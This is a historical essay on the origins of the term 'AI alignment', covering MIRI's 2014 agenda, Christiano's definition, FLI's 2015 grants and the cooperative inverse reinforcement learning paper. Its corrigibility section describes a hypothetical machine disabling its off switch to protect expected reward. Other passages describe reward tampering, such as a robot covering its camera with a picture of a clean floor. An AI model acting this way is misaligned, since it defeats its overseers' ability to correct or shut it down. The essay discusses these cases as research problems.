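MIRI replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in drafts of its research agenda between 23 October and 20 November 2014, according to a staff member who later reviewed them. Earlier drafts already contained phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", so the word wasn't entirely new to MIRI. Russell's essay appeared in the same few weeks, which fits the staff member's memory that the term came from Russell but doesn't prove it.

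MIRI released the finished agenda on 23 December (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In it, Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Building one would require making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, formally specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. "Value alignment" describes only the second task. Of the agenda's six research topics, one is value learning and four concern reliability, including how a machine should reason about a more intelligent successor.

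The remaining topic is corrigibility, meaning a machine's willingness to accept correction. Suppose a machine gets 100 points for finishing a task and nothing if its programmers switch it off first, which it estimates is 50% likely. It can expect 50 points on average if it leaves the off switch alone, but 99 if it loses one point by disabling the switch, so it has an incentive to disable it. The programmers could remove this incentive by giving the machine 100 points for being switched off, but if they give it a few points too many, it will have an incentive to press the switch itself. Soares and Fallenstein discussed a method by Stuart Armstrong for making a machine indifferent in this way, and judged it a partial solution.

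Learning values and accepting correction overlap more than the agenda's headings suggest. In a later MIRI paper, Taylor et al. (2016) note that people want protection from programmers' errors, so reducing that risk is itself a human value. A machine that fully shared human values would presumably accept correction. But correction matters most when the machine's values are wrong, and such a machine may not care about reducing that risk either. MIRI therefore had good reason to treat correction as a separate problem.

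### The reasons, and how well they hold up

Arbital's *AI alignment*, a page on a website where MIRI's researchers explained their ideas, compares building an advanced AI to launching a rocket, which people have to aim. "Control problem" can sound adversarial, as if the rocket were already pointing the wrong way and people had to fight it. "AI safety" makes the work sound like an extra, though engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for keeping bridges up. Russell had made the same point about fusion research, which includes containment as part of the work.

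MIRI's staff gave their other reasons from memory, years later. As the field grew, they wanted a more neutral term than "Friendly", which made the work sound as if it were only about giving machines nice values. They also avoided "value alignment" because people might take value learning to be the whole problem, or might think that a machine and a person each had values that had to be reconciled.

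According to one of these recollections, Russell and MIRI also understood "Friendly AI" differently. Russell took it to mean giving a machine good goals that defer to people, while MIRI took it to mean good behaviour achieved by any means, including boxing the machine or limiting its abilities. Both adopted the word "alignment" without noticing that they still meant different things.

The 2001 paper supports only part of this. Yudkowsky defined Friendliness by behaviour, but he rejected solutions that depend on limited intelligence and thought it prudent to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain an AI. The paper's subtitle also refers to "Benevolent Goal Architectures", so Russell's reading was natural. The 2014 agenda is also closer to Russell, since it defines "aligned" by the goals a system pursues and mentions containment only briefly, as research that might prove fruitful.

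According to the same recollection, Russell and MIRI both disliked Bostrom's term "control problem" in 2014. Even if Russell disliked the term then, he used "the Problem of Control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book. Soares, who had helped write the agenda, skimmed this account and said it didn't quite match his own memory.

MIRI's publications also complicate the claim that it avoided "value alignment". On 4 May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a new programme called "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems", and a note it published on 15 July still used that title. When the paper came out on 27 July, its title began with just "Alignment" (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016). Arbital still has a glossary of "Value Alignment Theory". MIRI may well have preferred the shorter name in 2014, but it kept using the longer one for at least another year and a half.

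### From good outcomes to good intentions

The July 2016 paper also changed the meaning of "aligned". It asked how to design learning systems whose behaviour is "aligned with the interests of the operators", whereas the 2014 agenda had required beneficial goals. Under the 2016 wording, a machine that simply obeyed its operators could count as aligned. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that total control over a superintelligence would give a small number of operators unprecedented power.

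A MIRI staff member later explained the change by saying that the institute had stopped expecting the first advanced AI to work out what would be best for humanity. It had turned to getting a machine to do something small and specific without side effects, and the standard example was making a pair of strawberries. MIRI's documents support this account. In May 2016 it described systems that carry out limited tasks on instruction, such as putting a strawberry in a room. It also discussed a machine asked to build a house for a homeless family, which should greatly change the family's life without tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials.

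Several of the eight research topics in the July paper don't require a full account of human values. For example, a cooking robot with an understocked fridge could avoid cooking the cat in two ways. It could detect its uncertainty about whether cats are food and check with a person. Or it could treat anything doubtful as not food, since overlooking some ingredients is safer than cooking a pet.

Arbital's definition, by contrast, became extremely broad. It describes AI alignment as the study of how to develop sufficiently advanced machines "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world", with value alignment as its primary subproblem. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected that almost everyone in AI could describe their work this way, including people who only make systems more capable.

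Christiano published a much narrower definition on 7 April 2018. An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". If A buys apples because it mistakenly believes H prefers them to oranges, it still counts as aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. Knowing H better would make A a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano also excluded techniques such as locking an AI in a secure box, which he considered part of the control problem.

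He had written about "AI control", following Bostrom, and explained in his post that he changed the name after some people raised concerns about it. He later recalled that a MIRI staff member had suggested "AI alignment" to him in a 2017 e-mail discussion, and that he had probably misunderstood the suggestion. He also said that MIRI's 2014 definition was basically the same as his. The comparison is fair as far as motives go, but "beneficial goals" excludes a dictator's goals and "what H wants" does not.

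| Name and date | Stubborn machine | Obedient machine | Weak machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI, 2001 | Fails if the mistake does harm | Fails | Fails |
| Value loading, 2014 | Nearly passes | Passes if the goals need only be yours | Fails |
| Control problem, 2014 | Fails if it acts against its makers | Passes if the owner built it | Passes while it stays weak |
| Value alignment (Russell), 2014 | Nearly passes | Fails | Fails |
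| AI alignment (MIRI), 2014 | Fails, since it won't cooperate with repairs | Fails | Not covered |
| AI alignment (MIRI), 2016 | Fails | Passes | Fails as it grows more capable |
| AI alignment (Christiano), 2018 | Fails, unless it has misread its operators | Passes | Fails |

Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety at Berkeley, liked Christiano's definition because it separates a machine's motivation from its competence. He thought a machine trying to help would make mistakes but would be much less likely to cause human extinction. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that some of the most urgent problems then fall under competence, where they sound less important. For example, a well-meaning AI might persuade people of a false moral theory, or give them new powers faster than their morals could adapt. Christiano conceded that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters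 most, and regretted having called the excluded problems less urgent, but he still wanted a word for the narrow problem.

Christiano was right to want a narrow definition, because researchers can't make much progress on a problem as wide as "good outcomes". But the narrow definition needs a separate argument about who the operators are and what they may ask for. Without that, a laboratory could solve alignment in Christiano's sense and sell the result to a would-be dictator.

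### How "AI alignment" won, and what it came to mean

In the same month as Christiano's definition, Shah started a newsletter with "alignment" in its name. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, followed in July 2018. By then Christiano had renamed his blog from AI Control to AI Alignment. OpenAI later had an alignment team, and in 2020 Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment". Much of this usage goes back at least partly to MIRI, which had persuaded Christiano to adopt the name.

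Not everyone who had supplied a rival name switched to "AI alignment". Russell settled on "control", which appears in the subtitle of his 2019 book. In slides for a January 2017 talk, Bostrom (2017) still listed "solve scalable control" among the things to do about superintelligence, along with solving intelligence itself and the governance of AI. "Value alignment" also remained common in academic papers, as the 2025 review of 172 articles shows. "AI alignment" overtook it mainly among researchers working on the risks of advanced systems.

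The word then reached a much wider group through large language models. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes how this happened with GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. If a user typed a list of fruits with their French translations and left the last translation blank, GPT-3 would fill it in. It could translate, but it didn't follow plain instructions until OpenAI trained it further. Closing the gap between what a machine can do and what it will do, which Davis had thought easy, became an everyday engineering problem. Developers did narrow the gap with more training, so Davis was not entirely wrong, at least for machines of that ability.

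Krueger complains that many researchers now say "alignment" when they mean getting a language model to do what they want. This usage covers the model's skill as well as its motives, since an AI can fail simply because it doesn't know how to do something. He also separates alignment from assurance, which means being able to tell whether an AI is aligned. He argues that when a company calls its model aligned, it means that its staff think the model is aligned, but people outside may hear a much stronger claim. In his view, all the common confusions about the word make the situation seem better than it is.

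## The January 2015 open letter and the funding call

In January 2015, a few weeks after MIRI began using "AI alignment" in public, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference, published an open letter and then invited applications for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". This was the first large grants programme for this kind of research. The label covered economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. Value alignment was only one part of it, and FLI mostly described that part in other words.

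### From Puerto Rico to Musk's $10 million

At the start of 2015, 79 people met in Puerto Rico for three days of talks called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), paid for the meeting, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge helped organise it. On 15 January, CSER (2015) announced that Musk, who had taken part, was giving $10 million for research grants.

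In the open letter that followed the conference, AI researchers argued that the field's success made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial, and that this work could start at once. The signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. FLI eventually counted more than 8,600 signatures.

*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), a repost of FLI's press release of 1 July 2015, credits the letter with prompting Musk to provide funding and quotes him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". But Musk already advised both FLI and CSER and had been warning about AI for months, so he hardly needed the letter to convince him that the subject mattered. It may instead have convinced him that serious researchers would accept funding to work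 on it.

Musk's summary was also a little stronger than what people had signed. The letter called for robust and beneficial AI, which probably few AI researchers would oppose. Someone who thought superintelligence was a distraction could still sign because of self-driving cars or unemployment, so the signatures are weak evidence that the field shared Russell's worry about objectives.

### The research priorities

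The letter was based on a longer document about research priorities, which became the article in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark retell the vacuum cleaner example. Russell and colleagues drafted the document with input from people at the conference. They began with short-term topics, such as which jobs machines will take over and in what order, whether governments should ban autonomous weapons, and legal liability. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, the manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths instead of thanks for the lives saved.

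The long-term topics concern machines that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most mental tasks. Russell and colleagues did not claim that such machines were likely soon. They argued that a more than negligible probability was enough to justify the research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. Unlike insurance, however, research done decades early may fail to help when it is needed, because it may turn out to be about the wrong kind of machine. One of the eventual grants went to Owen Cotton-Barratt at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford to model the choice between working on the problem now and leaving it until later.

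The article followed an earlier attempt to interest the profession, a panel that AAAI, the AI researchers' association, convened in 2008 and 2009. The panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, but its members still thought it worth studying how to keep complex systems from producing unexpected outcomes. Some people called the new agenda anti-AI, a description that Russell and colleagues "vigorously" rejected.

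### The terms of the call

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its request for proposals (RFP) in January, and its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) preserves the text. Reviewers were to judge whether each proposal was "topical" and "impactful". A topical project had to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI came to far exceed its abilities at the time, including work on near-term problems whose solutions might be first steps toward longer-term solutions. Impact meant expected benefit per dollar, so a project with a small chance of success could win funding if success would be important enough.

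FLI also wanted to fund research that nobody else would. It said the programme should "complement, not supplement, conventional funding", so it generally sought projects that were unlikely to win support from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic computer science, the US military's research agency DARPA, or companies. This condition was in tension with the one about topics, because almost any project on reliable software makes AI more robust, but much of that work already had other funders.

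FLI's rough plan was to spend half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education, but it said the actual shares would depend on the quality of the applications. One policy centre received 22% of the recommended money, while the four conference and education grants received less than 7%. The remaining 71% went to 32 research projects, most of them in computer science.

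Researchers had until 1 March to submit a project summary of 300 to 500 words, and those who passed this stage had until 17 May to submit a proposal of up to 15 pages. Nearly 300 applied, requesting a total of $105 million. On 1 July, FLI announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants, who received about one-fifteenth of the total requested.

Open Philanthropy, which added its own money, described some problems caused by this haste. The call had suggested $100,000 to $500,000 per project, but after input from reviewers, FLI told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000. Several applicants considered withdrawing because applying took too much work for the money, and some from leading institutions did withdraw strong proposals between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why deep learning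 was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Deep learning was behind most of the decade's progress in AI, and it later made alignment an everyday engineering problem.

### Why the totals differ

Sources give anything from $6 million to $11 million for the same programme. Most of the differences have simple explanations.

Musk pledged $10 million, and FLI planned to spend about $6 million of it in the first round. Open Philanthropy thought that too many good proposals would go unfunded at that level and contributed $1,186,000. This second source of money also let FLI fund short projects without leaving part of Musk's donation unused. FLI had to distribute Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If the panel committed the full $2 million for the first year but a quarter of it went to one-year projects, only $1.5 million would be due in the second year, and $500,000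 would sit unused.

Musk's $6 million and the extra grant total $7,186,000, the "about $7 million" that Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…*. Musk's whole pledge plus the extra grant gives the figure in the title of the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a page that is still online, gives a much lower figure.

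| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $6 million | Musk's money for the first round |
| $7,186,000 | The same, plus Open Philanthropy's grant |
| $7.1 million | Amount awarded, in FLI's annual report |
| $6,704,830 | Sum of the 37 recommended grants |
| $6.5 million | Amount awarded, on FLI's present page |
| $11 million | Musk's whole pledge plus Open Philanthropy's grant |

The 37 recommended amounts add up to about $400,000 less than the total awarded in FLI's annual report. FLI has not explained the gap. The rule about even payments may have left some of Musk's money unspent, and the $6.5 million may be what the teams received, but both explanations are guesses. The sum of the individual grants is the safest figure for comparing projects.

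### "Validity" instead of "value alignment"

The word "alignment" does not appear in the call. FLI listed four example topics for computer scientists: verification, validity, security and control. It summarised verification as "Did I build the system right?" and validity as "Did I build the right system?" Security meant stopping unauthorised people from manipulating a system, and control meant keeping meaningful human control over it once it was running.

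The funding call covered the problem of value alignment without using the phrase, since the problem belongs mainly under validity, as does the vacuum cleaner's faulty objective. FLI also wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is close to a plain-English definition of value alignment.

Russell and colleagues came nearer to the phrase in the published article, but only once, in the part on long-term validity. They wrote that "aligning the values" of powerful systems with people's own could be difficult, because it may be impractical to spell out people's preferences in advance for machines that act in many areas of life. Their example was a utility function that contains an entire body of law. Even a literal version is far beyond anyone's ability to write, and it would work badly, because legislators assume that the people applying a law will use judgment and share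 their background values, which a machine may lack.

Rewarding the machine for good behaviour has a different weakness, which is that a sophisticated agent may learn to control the reward signal. For instance, a cleaning robot that earns points when its camera shows a clean floor could cover the lens with a picture of one. Russell and colleagues therefore suggested research on machines that learn values while they run, for example by inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had recommended on Edge.

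Surprisingly, the article avoids the phrase that Russell, its first author, had put into print only weeks before the conference. It was a joint document, however. Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah had a large part in the first version, and more than a dozen others commented, including economists and lawyers. A new phrase from one participant's essay would have been a strange heading for questions about unemployment and drones. The article also treats the alignment of values as a long-term problem, whereas Russell had argued on Edge that household robots and self-driving cars would soon need it too.

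### The words the grantees used

FLI published summaries or technical abstracts for all 37 grants, which show how many of the applicants had picked up the new vocabulary by the spring of 2015. If each text is counted once and titles are left out, "value alignment" occurs three times, all in Russell's abstract. "AI alignment" occurs nine times, five in MIRI's texts and four in those of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills.

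FLI's own label, "robust and beneficial", was hardly more common, appearing in three of the grants. Six mention "human values". The only other project to use any form of the word "align" was that of Francesca Rossi, then at the University of Padova, who wanted machines to follow moral values "always aligned to humans'". Russell, MIRI and CFAR together received $704,484, or 10.5% of the recommended money.

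Russell received the largest of the Future of Life Institute's 32 project grants, $342,727 for a project titled *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. He proposed to build a mathematical framework for value alignment and to test methods of achieving it. The grant also gave him money to study a question he had left open on Edge, which was how much harm small errors in alignment do as machines get better at making decisions.

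The rest of Russell's project dealt with the limits of human and machine thinking. People have not cured cancer, he pointed out, but a machine shouldn't conclude from this that they don't care about it. Suppose a machine starts out thinking it equally likely that people care and that they don't. If it assumes that people who care would already have found a cure, the absence of one proves to it that they don't. If it instead allows a 95% chance that people who care would still have failed by now, its confidence that they care falls only from 50% to about 49%:

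P(care | no cure) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49.

A machine that learns from people's behaviour needs a good idea of what they are able to do before it can infer what they want. The "metareasoning" in the title is reasoning about how much to reason. A machine could keep refining its estimate of human preferences indefinitely, but a self-driving car has to brake in time. Russell wanted to know how a machine should weigh the benefit of more reasoning against the harm of delay.

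MIRI received $250,000 for a project with the same title as its 2014 agenda. The project concerned how to ensure that powerful AI systems "behave in ways that are reliably aligned with human interests", which MIRI called the AI alignment problem. MIRI took as its model Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 worked out the basic equation of rocket flight and sketched a multistage rocket, decades before anyone built one. MIRI likewise planned to study very simple imaginary agents, including corrigible ones. The project also covered "ontology identification". For example, if a machine is given a goal about trees but its picture of the world contains only atoms, it has to work out which atoms the goal is about.

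In its list of highlights, FLI described MIRI's project as being about "how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values". MIRI had written about the machine's behaviour and people's interests, but FLI's description gave the machine interests of its own that had to be brought into line. MIRI's staff hoped to avoid this misunderstanding, among others, by not using "value alignment", but the term "AI alignment" did not prevent it.

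CFAR received a grant to run a workshop for 45 promising AI students. It argued in its application that even very clever people have biases that are likely to distort their judgement on AI alignment. It described the problem as making sure that any superintelligence "remains aligned with human values", and credited FLI with the name "AI alignment problem". FLI had not used that name in the call, and Russell and colleagues did not use it in the published article. CFAR may have seen it in another FLI document, but the name more probably came from MIRI.

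Other grantees worked on the same problem without using either phrase. Long Ouyang of Theiss Research used the call's word and defined "valid behavior" as computers performing "tasks that people actually want them to do". He was interested in programs that write other programs from a few examples. Such a program can be truthful without being helpful. For example, it might answer "a" when asked for a word that starts with the letter a. Owain Evans at Oxford wanted to infer people's preferences from their choices while allowing for procrastination and bad planning. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, proposed machines that do what a human operator would have done if the operator had been involved. Open Philanthropy grouped the projects of Russell, Evans and Christiano as attempts to have machines learn what people value.

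A count of phrases therefore understates how much of the money went to the problem, but it is good evidence about the vocabulary. Half a year after Russell's essay, he was still the only winner using "value alignment", and only MIRI and CFAR used "AI alignment". The call funded Russell's work on value alignment, but no one else could have learned the phrase from its wording.

### The NSF letter and the two university centres

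The clearest sign of influence on a government funder came eight weeks after the grants. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015), dated 28 August, invited proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. The topics included measuring a system's uncertainty about its own performance, self-diagnosis and self-repair, and "how to ensure system behavior after deployment". The letter offered no new money, and proposals would compete with all others in the existing Robust Intelligence programme.

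In its later review of the grant, Open Philanthropy reported that Russell had argued for including some language similar to FLI's call. It believed that Hector Munoz-Avila, one of the two NSF programme directors listed as contacts in the NSF letter, had approached Russell partly because of the open letter, but it wasn't sure whether the grants programme had anything to do with it. This account is second-hand, and NSF mentioned neither Russell nor FLI, but it is specific and plausible. The line about behaviour after deployment resembles FLI's topic of control after a system "begins to operate".

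NSF wrote nothing about values or where a system's objective comes from. It came closest with the aim of ensuring that intelligent systems "behave as intended". Self-monitoring alone would not help much with a wrong objective. The vacuum cleaner that dumps and re-collects its dirt could score extremely well on every check of its own performance. The letter is closer to another FLI grant, under which Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, AAAI's president, studied how learning systems can detect that they are failing to cope with a new situation. So if Russell did influence NSF, it took up only the "robust" half of FLI's label.

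Private funding did more to spread the phrase. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research-funding charity, awarded £10 million over ten years for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as partners. The centre opened in October 2016 and made value alignment one of its early research subjects. A separate joint Oxford–Cambridge centre, which Bostrom had proposed to FLI, received $1.5 million of the July 2015 money to study AI policy. That centre ran a workshop called "The Control Problem in AI", with value alignment as one of many items on the programme.

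Open Philanthropy granted $5,555,550 over five years to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, about sixteen times his FLI grant and more than four-fifths of what FLI recommended for all 37 teams. Its reasons had more to do with building a field than with any particular theory. It thought an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a subject and make it easier for researchers to start working on it. Conn (2016), reporting the launch for FLI on 31 August 2016, wrote that the centre would focus on "research around value alignment".

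The centre grew partly out of work under the FLI grant. In the spring of 2016, Russell and two colleagues taught a graduate course at Berkeley called "Human-Compatible AI" to about 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates. The group kept meeting weekly afterwards. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, lists the course among the grant's results, along with Russell's November 2015 lecture "Value Alignment".

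By September 2016, FLI's own language had changed. Kumar's profile from that month reprints Conn's article on King Midas, which introduces value alignment as a phrase that "often pops up" in discussions of AI safety and ethics. FLI's call for proposals, written twenty months earlier, had not used the phrase at all. FLI's staff spent their days in such discussions, so their impression doesn't show how common the phrase was elsewhere.

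### Open Philanthropy's verdict

Open Philanthropy reviewed its contribution about a year and a half after the projects began, and reported FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. The workshop count includes those that grantees only took part in. FLI's programme page also lists 43 publications. If these are the same 43, not all of them are peer-reviewed, because the list includes a working paper and two technical reports, one of them from 2013, two years before the grants.

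In its review, Open Philanthropy thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It was less impressed by six policy and strategy projects, which it probably would not have funded. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without the grants.

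In its review, Open Philanthropy also said it had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address" AI safety while the researchers carry on with work they would have done anyway, which is a reason not to take grant titles at face value. It did not name any projects or estimate how common this was. The call had made such relabelling easy by accepting anything that made AI more robust. Its condition about conventional funding was meant to prevent this, but reviewers had to guess from a proposal alone what a researcher would otherwise have done. Small budgets may have added to the temptation to attach a grant to research already under way. Many of the projects ran for three years at an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

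Open Philanthropy was reviewing its own grant, and the people involved had close ties to the work they were judging. The review includes opinions of the projects from Dewey, who had co-written the research priorities and helped FLI run the call before joining Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, sat on the selection panel, and Open Philanthropy concluded that his presence had probably helped. It also praised a workshop organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a grantee and one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. FLI's staff read the text before publication. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of these ties and repeatedly stated that it had low confidence in its judgements because it hadn't examined the projects in depth.

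The review is more believable where it goes against Open Philanthropy's own interests. Open Philanthropy thought its money had added relatively little to the programme's wider effects, since the call would have gone ahead without it. Howie Lempel, who had managed the grant, believed taking part was worth the money but was less sure it was worth his time. The worry about relabelling also goes against Open Philanthropy's interests, and it matters for the history of the phrase. A researcher can add "value alignment" to a proposal or a paper without changing the work, so anyone tracing the spread of the phrase has to check what people did under that name.

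## The phrase in research papers from 2015 to 2018

Russell named a problem in his essay but did not define it precisely enough for anyone to prove anything about it. In June 2016, he and three colleagues at Berkeley defined it as a game between a person and a robot. Other researchers soon built on the game, whereas hardly anyone had noticed when Shapiro and Shachter gave "value alignment" an exact meaning in 2002. By 2017, the phrase was familiar enough for critics to put it in the title of a paper against it.

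### Value learning in 2015

Some of the first technical work after the essay used other names for the problem. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considered a superintelligent machine told to find a way to rid a human body of cancer cells without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources for the research or kidnapping people to experiment on.

Adding rules helps less than one might expect. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building a machine to maximise it. Soares pointed out that such a machine would mostly make huge numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that look happy. If the programmers insist on real people, the machine can drug them. If they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Each rule blocks one method, but the machine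 still maximises the same count. Hibbard later accepted this flaw in his proposal. Soares also quoted Russell's remark about variables that an objective leaves out, so the essay's argument appeared in a technical report within three months, under the name "value learning".

Soares looked instead at training the machine on examples. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in a video, but a program can learn to recognise them from labelled pictures. Perhaps a machine could learn to recognise good outcomes in the same way. But examples can mislead too. In an old parable of machine learning, a program learns to spot tanks hidden in woods and then fails on new photographs, because all the pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the program had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, a machine that has seen high ratings only for real, happy people may give high ratings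 to anything smiling and human-shaped.

Soares wanted machines to notice such gaps in their examples and ask about them. But a machine that can't tell which gaps matter might ask so many questions about wind patterns and hills that the programmers lose interest before it asks whether people need brains.

In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong looked for a way to stop a machine from interfering with how it learns values, a danger also described in MIRI's 2014 agenda. Armstrong found a full solution for machines that assign probabilities to different utility functions, but warned that this design might be too restrictive.

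### The cooperative game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, opens with Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine, followed by the examples of King Midas and the vacuum cleaner. It then proposes "a formal definition of the value alignment problem". Its funders included FLI and the new Berkeley centre, but also DARPA, one of the conventional funders that FLI had wanted to complement.

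Russell had suggested on Edge that a robot could learn what people want by watching them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in the simplest version of that idea. One is that the robot could learn from its owner to want coffee for itself, an outcome Russell had already ruled out. This can be prevented by giving the robot a permanent objective of maximising its owner's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

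The other fault, which is harder to fix, is that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task like an expert, as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there. But making a quick cup of coffee is a poor way to teach somebody to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does, but neither behaviour fits the assumption.

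In the game, a person and a robot share a world whose current state is s. The letter θ stands for the person's preferences. Play goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ. Both players know how likely each value was, but only the person sees which one came up.
2. Both players look at the state. The person chooses an action h and the robot an action r, and each sees what the other did.
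3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, h, r; θ).
4. The world moves to a new state, and they go back to step 2.

The best pair of strategies is the one that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ × R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ) ],

where the sum runs over the time steps t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this formula mentions teaching or learning. Because the reward is shared and the robot starts out ignorant, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning.

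Problems with two decision-makers who know different things are usually extremely hard to solve. This game is easier because the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that they could turn it into a problem for a single decision-maker, with one hidden state for each combination of world state s and preferences θ. A world with 100 states and 10 possible sets of preferences gives 1,000 combinations. They also proved that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and the probability it assigns to each θ, without remembering the whole history. The reduced problem can still be very hard to solve.

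The paper also contrasts robots with human employees. An employee has desires of their own, but a robot doesn't, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues held that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information. If the designers knew the right reward function, they could program it in. Their definition is therefore narrower than MIRI's "AI alignment", which also covers getting a machine to pursue its given goals reliably. A robot in the game has a good reason to accept correction, because it learns something about θ each time, but this holds only if its designers have already built it to maximise the person's reward.

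### Paperclips and staples

The paper illustrates the value of teaching with an example about office supplies. The person makes two items, which can be two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person puts a weight θ between 0 and 1 on paperclips, and the reward for making p paperclips and q staples is

R = θ × p + (1 − θ) × q.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert who considers only the present turn makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot expects expert behaviour, so it concludes that θ is below 0.5. If all values were equally likely at the start, its average estimate is now 0.25, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot does best by acting on this average. At 0.25, 90 staples would be worth 67.5 and 50 of each would be worth 50, so the robot makes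 90 staples. They are actually worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to the person.

If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the person has no preference between the two. At a weight of 0.5, 90 staples would be worth 45 and 50 of each would be worth 50, so the robot makes 50 of each.

| The person makes | The robot's estimate of θ | The robot makes | Total reward when θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
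| Two staples | 0.25 | 90 staples | 1.02 + 45.90 = 46.92 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 on the first turn and gains 4.1 on the second. Making two staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each always leads to 51, so the person should switch to one of each once θ rises above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the person should switch to two paperclips above 51/92, or about 0.554. The paper gives the same limits. An expert, by contrast, would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

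The example proves that acting like an expert isn't always the best way to teach, but the average benefit of teaching is small because only about 11% of the possible weights fall between the two limits. Averaged over all weights, the total is 69 for the expert and about 69.3 for the teacher. The argument for teaching therefore depends on how often real tasks resemble the example with a weight of 0.49, where a tiny preference leads a badly informed robot to make 90 of one item.

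### What the experiment tested

The main experiment used a simulated robot on a map divided into squares, some more rewarding than others. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered the robot from the middle of the map while the robot's learning program observed. In the second half, the robot restarted from a random square and steered itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of steering in the first half. The expert collected as much reward as possible, which meant going straight to the best area and staying there. From this the robot learned where the best area was and little else. The teacher chose the path with the highest value of

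reward − η × mismatch.

The mismatch measures how far the places on the path differ from those the robot would expect, on average, from somebody with these preferences. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to reduce it. In the paper's example, the teacher visited both of the map's good areas, and the robot gained a much better understanding of the whole map.

The test used 500 randomly chosen reward functions and tried both kinds of steering on each, in a simpler version with 3 features and a harder one with 10. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of the preferences instead of the true ones. A robot that earns 7 points when it could have earned 10 has a regret of 3. The teacher did better than the expert on regret and on two measures of how accurately the robot had learned the preferences, with F above 962 and p below 0.0001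 for all three. F values that high make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how much reward the teaching saved.

A second test varied how closely the robot expected the person's behaviour to follow their preferences. The robot did best with an intermediate setting. It learned nothing from watching if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, many different preferences led to the same path, so the person could not show the robot which ones they held.

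No people took part in either test. The simulated teacher knew its own preferences exactly and knew how the robot learned. Few owners of a household robot would know either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users will teach this way, which is plausible, but the experiment shows only that users would benefit if they did. The researchers also admitted that their method for finding the best pair of strategies assumes somebody can program both players, which is "clearly infeasible in reality".

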